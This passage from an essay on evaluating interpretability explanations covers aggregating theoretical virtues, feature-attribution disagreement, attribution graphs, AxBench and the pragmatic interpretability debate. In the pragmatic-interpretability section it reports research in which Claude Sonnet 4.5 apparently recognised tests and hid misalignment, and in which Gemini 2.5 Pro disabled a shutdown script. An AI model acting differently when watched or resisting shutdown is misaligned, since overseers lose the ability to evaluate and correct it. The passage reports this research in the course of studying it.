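Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the condition that a rule must handle every combination of rankings, because new data can change which theory fits best but cannot make a complicated theory simple. To show how much this matters, he builds a model called Toy Science, in which a theory is a set of possible worlds. A theory fits the data better if its worlds are more like those the data allow, and it is as complex as its least complex world.

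In one example, seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings if ties are allowed. With two criteria, an unrestricted domain would contain 47,293², or about 2.2 billion, pairs of rankings. But the example has only 511 possible data sets, so at most 511 pairs can occur, and the ranking by simplicity is the same in all of them.

In the circle of A, B and C, simplicity does not change with the data, and neither does scope if we measure it by unification. Only the ranking by accuracy can then change. Of its six possible orders without ties, only A, B, C produces the circle. Majority comparison remains unreliable because that order can still occur.

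Other rules can now meet the remaining three conditions, but they may not be sensible. One such rule ignores accuracy completely and ranks the explanations C, B, A whatever the data are. No single virtue dictates this order, and it is consistent with the only unanimous verdict that can arise, that C is better than A.

Morreau also proves a version of Arrow's theorem that needs less variety in how theories rank. It can apply when one rule has to cover many choices between different theories, because different theories can rank in many ways even if each theory's simplicity is fixed. He finds enough variety in Toy Science but leaves open whether real science has it. This version is a bigger problem for a general standard for explanations of networks, because such a standard would have to cover explanations nobody has proposed yet.

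### Putting the virtues into bits

If we use logarithms to base 2, the framework measures accuracy, co-explanation, precision and description length all in bits. Hard-to-varyness (hv) is log accuracy minus description length, and Bayesian statistics gives a reason to weight the two equally. If an explanation of length k has a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, the explanation with the highest hv is also the most probable one given the data. An extra bit of length is then worthwhile only if it at least doubles the probability of the data.

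Here are invented numbers for A, B and C that match the earlier rankings by accuracy and simplicity. The shortest total is best.

| Explanation | Bits left unexplained | Length in bits | Total | Total if A's length is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 120 | 140 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| C | 90 | 70 | 160 | 160 |

B is the best explanation, and the ranking is no longer circular. Log accuracy already includes co-explanation, which is how well an explanation connects the observations, so giving it a separate vote would count it twice.

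However, the result depends on how we measure complexity. The last column uses a language in which A takes only 80 bits to write. A is still the longest explanation, so neither ranking changes, but it now has the best total. Parsimony could give yet another result. It counts entities rather than bits, so we would need to decide how many bits each entity is worth. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that this choice affects which sparse autoencoder dictionary is best.

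Using more inputs also favours the explanation that fits better. With ten times as many similar inputs, A's total becomes about 320 bits and B's about 650, so A ranks higher even in the original language. Scientists often have limited data, but anyone with access to a network can run it on more inputs. With enough inputs, the bare weights would have a lower total than any explanation that kept making mistakes at a steady rate. Choosing how many inputs to count is therefore another way of choosing how much accuracy matters.

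Some virtues have no natural place in the total. Nomologicity, for example, has no numerical measure. Precision is measured in bits, but Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the probability of the actual data, so someone who values precision for its own sake would have to give precise explanations a higher prior. Two researchers could disagree about how much higher, just as Kuhn's scientists disagree about how much weight to give each virtue.

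A list of virtues can rule out an explanation that is worse than a rival on every count, even without agreed weights. Among the proofs about networks that find the largest number, the basic sub-cubic proof took less computation than the version with simplified attention and guaranteed more accuracy on average. If only those two virtues matter, no choice of weights would reverse that order. But without weights, the list does not rank the basic sub-cubic proof against the cubic one, because each is better on one count.

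## How researchers judge explanations case by case

People usually choose between two explanations even when neither a proof nor an agreed score shows which is better. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how data scientists make this choice for feature attributions.

### How practitioners choose between attributions

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked instead at the top features, their order, and their signs.

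One data scientist saw two explanations of the same refused loan. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The data scientist said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That is a sensible way to judge a model if we already know which explanation is faithful. It doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because the second might faithfully describe a faulty model.

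Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that the amount of disagreement varied with the kind of data. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001. The high correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP is limited evidence that either is accurate, because they work in nearly the same way and may well make the same mistakes.

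They then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The explanations concerned a small network trained to reproduce the risk scores of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 68 per cent of responses, the participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They gave three main kinds of reason for relying on one over the other:

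| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in general, for example because of its theory or because its paper is more recent | 33% |
| The explanation fits the participant's intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the right methods for data in tables | 23% |

None of these reasons involves testing the network. Relying on intuition means judging whether an explanation seems plausible, and the other two reasons would favour the same method whatever the network did. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradients × Input in only 7.0 per cent of those that involved it. Because they knew which method had produced each explanation, this difference may partly reflect how well known the two methods are.

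Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements in it. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one that was easiest to run. Five had no way to decide. Two would try to measure faithfulness, but they would still have to choose a measure. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, but this is only 12 people out of 14.

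*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but the training changes the model, and two explainers can agree and both be wrong.

### An attribution graph from hypothesis to verdict

Researchers who can experiment on a network have better ways to choose between explanations. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also contains the Dallas experiment, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

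Lindsey and colleagues proposed that the model chooses possible endings for the second line in advance and writes towards them. They based this on the attribution graph, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, because a language model writes one word at a time. If it improvised, it would start the second line without having chosen an ending, and would choose a word that rhymed with "grab it" and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

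They tested this by changing the features in the model itself:

- Suppressing the planned words at the line break, or putting others in their place, strongly changed which word the model was likely to end on.
- Making such a change at any other position had no effect on the ending.
- Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, where the model replaced "like" with a word that led towards "habit".
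- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

The change to the middle of the line is the hardest to explain as improvisation, because a model that had not yet chosen an ending would not be expected to prepare for it. The injections show that the result holds for more than one poem. They are weaker evidence of what the model does without intervention, since a feature can have a strong effect when researchers force it on and little effect otherwise. Suppression is better evidence on this point because it removes something the model was already using.

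Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had compelling evidence of planning, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may miss some of the plans.

The tools can miss things partly because the graph describes a replacement model, in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret replace the original's MLP neurons. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, but the graph does not explain them. Some of the tests are also easier to pass than they appear, because with the method Lindsey and colleagues used, changes to certain early features are bound to have the direct effects that the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to how the model's actual output changes.

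Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, though they call this difficult to quantify. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The team itself judged which insights were satisfying, and we can't tell from the estimate whether the other prompts lack a simple explanation or just need a better tool. The researchers defend this kind of judgement by comparing their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. A 2024 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* had similarly suggested that qualitative research may be more central to interpretability than to other fields.

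### Comparison with simpler tools

Researchers can also judge an explanation by using it for a task and checking whether it does better than a simpler alternative. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for sparse autoencoders and other ways of finding concepts in a model's activations. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers across two Gemma models from Google, and set two tasks.

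In the detection task, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. Some of the texts are deliberately misleading because they use a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. In the steering task, the method has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it addresses the request, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

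score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score 0, so even a fluent answer gets 0 if it never mentions the bridge.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA: retrain the model by adjusting a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
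| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe: train a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | – |

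The autoencoders did badly on both tasks, although the concepts came from the labels of their own features. Poor labels partly explain the low detection score. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the automatic labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations, did almost as well as the features picked with labelled examples, so the detection task may not require much understanding of the model.

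The methods also rank differently on the two tasks. A linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst methods for steering, so it would be a good choice for monitoring a model but not for controlling one.

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can steer almost as well as LoRA if supervised examples are used to select and label the features. That would be a large improvement on 0.165, though LoRA was itself well behind prompting. It also means that the original comparison tested a particular combination of dictionary, labels and selection rule, any of which could have caused a poor score.

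Prompting performed best on the steering task without explaining anything. A person can ask a model to mention a bridge without knowing how it represents bridges. The result is good evidence against using an autoencoder for steering, but it doesn't show whether the autoencoder's features describe the model correctly.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's group at Google DeepMind made usefulness its main standard. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he described how the group had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends that researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then measure progress on a "proxy task", a concrete problem in today's models that stands in for the goal. It also recommends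 trying simple methods such as prompting first, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

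In the post's main example, Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The team had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. According to the post, anyone using this approach has to check that the new behaviour comes from removing the recognition and is not a side effect of the change.

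The Google DeepMind team sometimes explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. While solving a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. If so, a clear instruction that shutdown took priority should stop it disabling the script. The model always complied when given that instruction. This supports the explanation, although a model that obeys explicit priorities could have complied whatever had caused its earlier behaviour.

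Critics object that this approach gives up on understanding. One commenter on the post argued that nobody could have expected Newton or Darwin to predict the practical value of their theories, and that research aimed at practical results within ten years would miss such discoveries. The team concedes that this might be true and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do because they enjoy it.

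In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He argues that a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and points to progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues against measuring interpretability research by its effect on a chosen downstream metric. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* holds that each side has seen something important and missed something else.

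The critics are right that a tool can succeed on a task for reasons that will not last. The pragmatic post gives an example. A lie detector that detects only the explicit thought "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such thoughts and fail against a more careful liar. An accurate account of how the model deceives people might reveal this weakness in advance. But Gao's argument is about the value of understanding once researchers have it, and they still need a way to tell whether they do. The post suggests that the proxy task can be a prediction that follows from the explanation and could turn out false. Supporters of both approaches could accept that test.

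### Explanations as answers to questions

A task makes explanations comparable by fixing what they are for. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a general account of this dependence in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that such a question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact to be explained, such as that the model answered "Austin".
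- The contrast class is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind, such as the names of other state capitals.
- The relevance relation determines what sort of fact counts as an answer, such as a cause inside the network or a pattern in its training data.

The Dallas experiment shows why the contrast class matters. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prepare it to name a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. The Dallas features therefore explain why the model said Austin and not Sacramento, while the capital-naming features explain why it said Austin and not a word that isn't a capital. Both explanations are true of the same network, and which is better depends on the question being asked.

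In attribution methods, the baseline plays a similar part, which is why changing it changed the Shapley values for the lender's applicant.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that van Fraassen's account lets anything explain anything, because it puts no limits on the relevance relation, the relation a fact must have to the topic of a question to count as an answer. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and takes the influence of the stars as the relevance relation. A true description of the planets' positions at his birth could then count as an excellent explanation. More generally, for any two true statements we can define a relation that holds only between those two, which makes the first the only possible explanation of the second. Similarly, we can define a score in terms of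 an explanation method so that the method always scores best.

The natural reply is to count only relations that good science recognises, which excludes astrology. Interpretability has less settled science to appeal to, and people who offer rival explanations disagree about which relations should count. Experiments help, because we can require that changing the cited fact would have changed the outcome to something else in the contrast class. Unlike the planets, the Dallas features pass this test. But the test doesn't settle cases like the lender example, where clearing only one of the two missed payments wouldn't change the outcome.

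### What the listener already believes

In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) start from the counterfactual explanation, which cites a fact that would have changed the outcome had it been different. They argue that a good explanation must also take into account how strongly the listener already believes each possible fact. They use this definition to examine why the outputs of language models are hard to explain.

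For example, a lender might reject an applicant whom it would have accepted if she had less debt or no missed payment on her record. She knows about the debt but not about the missed payment, which is a clerical error. Both facts pass the counterfactual test, but only the missed payment is new to her, and she can act on it. The debt may be more informative to a bank employee who has just read her payment record.

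Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat faithfulness as a well-defined relation between an explanation and a model, with no mention of a listener. This is compatible with a definition that includes the listener if the two answer different questions. The network determines which statements about it are true, and the listener's knowledge helps determine which of those statements are worth making. Including the listener does require someone to find out what the listener believes, which is difficult when an explanation is meant for thousands of people.

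One way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps its audience predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tried this with models' explanations of their own answers. Both people and language models acting as judges predicted the models' answers to altered questions better after seeing the explanations. The size of the benefit depended on who was judging and on how the researchers altered the questions, which the paper describes as part of the evaluation "rather than a neutral choice".

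### What makes a judgement more reliable

Some of these verdicts deserve much more trust than others, partly because the researchers took precautions that are easy to copy. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects of changing them. Researchers who choose a label after seeing the effects can often find one that fits. With 20 candidate labels that each have a 5 per cent chance of matching the result by luck, the chance that at least one matches is 64 per cent. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues similarly chose the strength of each intervention on half of the requests and scored it on the other half.

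It also helps to decide beforehand what will count as a success. In one of the poems, injecting "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare". A researcher should count this as a success if they think the feature stands for an animal, but not if they think it stands for a particular word. Researchers who haven't settled on an interpretation before the experiment may be tempted to accept either one afterwards.

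An experiment is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. The poem experiment was convincing because the team started with the hypothesis that the model improvised, then looked for effects that improvisation would not produce. In the dispute over networks trained on group operations, by contrast, altering the activations gave results that seemed to support the coset account even in a network where it could not be right. Simple baselines such as prompting or counting words are also rivals, because they show how much of a success can be achieved without explaining the network.

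Readers also need to know about the failures, because twenty convincing case studies mean much more if they come from 80 attempts than from 8,000. The estimate of a quarter is rough, but readers learn far more from it, and from the admission that plans appeared in only half of the poems, than they would from a collection of successes.

Finally, someone other than the explanation's author should judge it, preferably without knowing where it came from. The pragmatic post describes a study by Marks and colleagues in which one group of researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and another group tried to discover it. If the participants in Krishna and colleagues' study had judged unlabelled explanations, they could not have chosen KernelSHAP for its reputation. Automatic judges are only partly independent. In AxBench, language models wrote the example texts, composed the steering prompts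 and rated the answers, so prompting may have scored higher because the prompts and ratings reflected the same idea of what it means to express a concept.

### Why judgement cannot guide an automatic search

Human judgement, even when careful, is too slow to guide a search for good explanations. Training an explainer means comparing an enormous number of candidates. A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, and that excludes the time needed to consider how the features interact.

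A language model could judge the explanations instead, but its ratings would be as subject to Goodhart's law as any other score. It is also hard to write the researchers' standards as a program. The Alignment Research Center, for example, has strong opinions about which methods are "mechanistic" but no definition that a computer could apply. Careful judges may also disagree, like the scientists Kuhn described, who shared values but weighed them differently, so anyone designing a search for explanations would have to choose which judges it should satisfy.

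Researchers can still automate part of the work. Lindsey and colleagues use an automatic method to build each graph and discard the less important connections. People then group the features, decide what the graph implies and test those implications on the original model. The automatic method never optimises for the results of these experiments, so they remain a fair check on what it finds. Each attempt takes up a researcher's time, and three-quarters of attempts lead to no satisfying explanation.
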